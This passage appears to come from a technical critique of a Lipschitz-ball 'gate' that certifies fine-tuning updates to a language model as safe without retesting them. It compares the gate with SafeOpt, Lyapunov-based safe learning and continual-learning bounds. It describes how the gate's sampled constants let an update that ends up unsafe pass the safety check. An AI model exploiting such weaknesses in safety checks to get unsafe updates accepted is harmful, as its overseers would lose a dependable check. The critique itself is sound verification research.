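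More fundamentally, a pass-or-fail test has no useful Lipschitz constant. In a test of ten prompts, the share passed stays at 1.0 as the weights change, then jumps to 0.9 when one answer becomes unsafe. The slope is zero until the jump, where it becomes infinite. Estimating L from small perturbations that don't change any result would give zero. If L instead measures how fast the model's output scores change, dividing a share of prompts by L mixes units.

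A valid certificate could use the margin between output scores. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, it writes exactly the same safe answers as long as every token in them keeps its lead over the runner-up. The radius is then m/(√2·L), as for an image classifier, where m is the smallest lead in any of the answers and L bounds the change in the scores. If m were 0.01 and 90.59 were a valid L, the radius would be 0.00008, about 140 times smaller than the one in the experiment. *SafeAdapt* deals with a similar difficulty by replacing a yes-or-no safety condition with a differentiable substitute that gives a one-sided guarantee.

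A second run used 50 prompts from five categories of attack. The gate accepted 151 updates without testing them, which saved 7,550 prompt evaluations. Of the 49 updates it tested, 20 failed. At the end of the run, the model passed 98 per cent of the prompts and was rated unsafe on the test.

That last result is hard to reconcile with a working gate. Every model the gate accepts should either have passed the test or lie inside a ball around a model that did. If the final model was unsafe, either a ball contained an unsafe model or the program kept an update that the test had rejected. Scrivens nevertheless concludes that the guarantee of no false acceptances does not depend on the choice of test. Scrivens states narrower limitations, namely that the constants at this scale are estimates and that the ten prompts demonstrate the mechanism but do not establish that a model is safe to use.

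### Earlier methods that expand a safe region

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning had already used Lipschitz bounds to extend a safe region step by step. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tunes the settings of a system without trying any that might be unsafe. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of plausible values at every point, to the measurements so far. Let l(x) be the lower end of the range for safety at a setting x, and h the required level. SafeOpt allows a new setting x′ if

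l(x) − L·‖x − x′‖ ≥ h

for some setting x that it already considers safe. This means that x′ lies within (l(x) − h)/L of x, so SafeOpt uses the ball rule with a statistical margin. It keeps all its balls instead of only the latest one, and it deliberately measures points that could enlarge the safe region.

Scrivens notes that the ball check is deterministic and its computation grows in proportion to the number of weights, while SafeOpt's guarantee is probabilistic and its computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. But the ball check offers more certainty only if L is proven. With a sampled L, its probability of being wrong is unknown, whereas SafeOpt's failure probability is specified under explicit assumptions. The original SafeOpt also requires a known L, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding one.

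In 2017, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues used a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that must fall as a system settles. If it falls everywhere inside a region bounded by one of its level sets, the system cannot leave that region. Their method learns a model of how the system moves and checks the condition on a grid of states, using Lipschitz constants to cover the gaps between grid points. With more data, it can enlarge the region and improve the controller. The region is a set of physical states, so the weights can change a lot if the resulting behaviour stays stable. The ball verifier would reject such a change because it measures how far the weights move. Scrivens tested a simplified gate based on the Lyapunov idea and found many false acceptances, but that result is weak evidence about the original method.

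Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoid sampled slopes by proving a bound over a whole region of weights. When a model learns several tasks in sequence, they compute a region for each task and keep the weights inside the intersection of all of them. The intersection can only shrink as tasks are added, which leaves less room to learn. Ball chaining can leave its first region, but it must rerun the old scenarios each time it moves the centre. The intersection method still works after the data from earlier tasks have been deleted.
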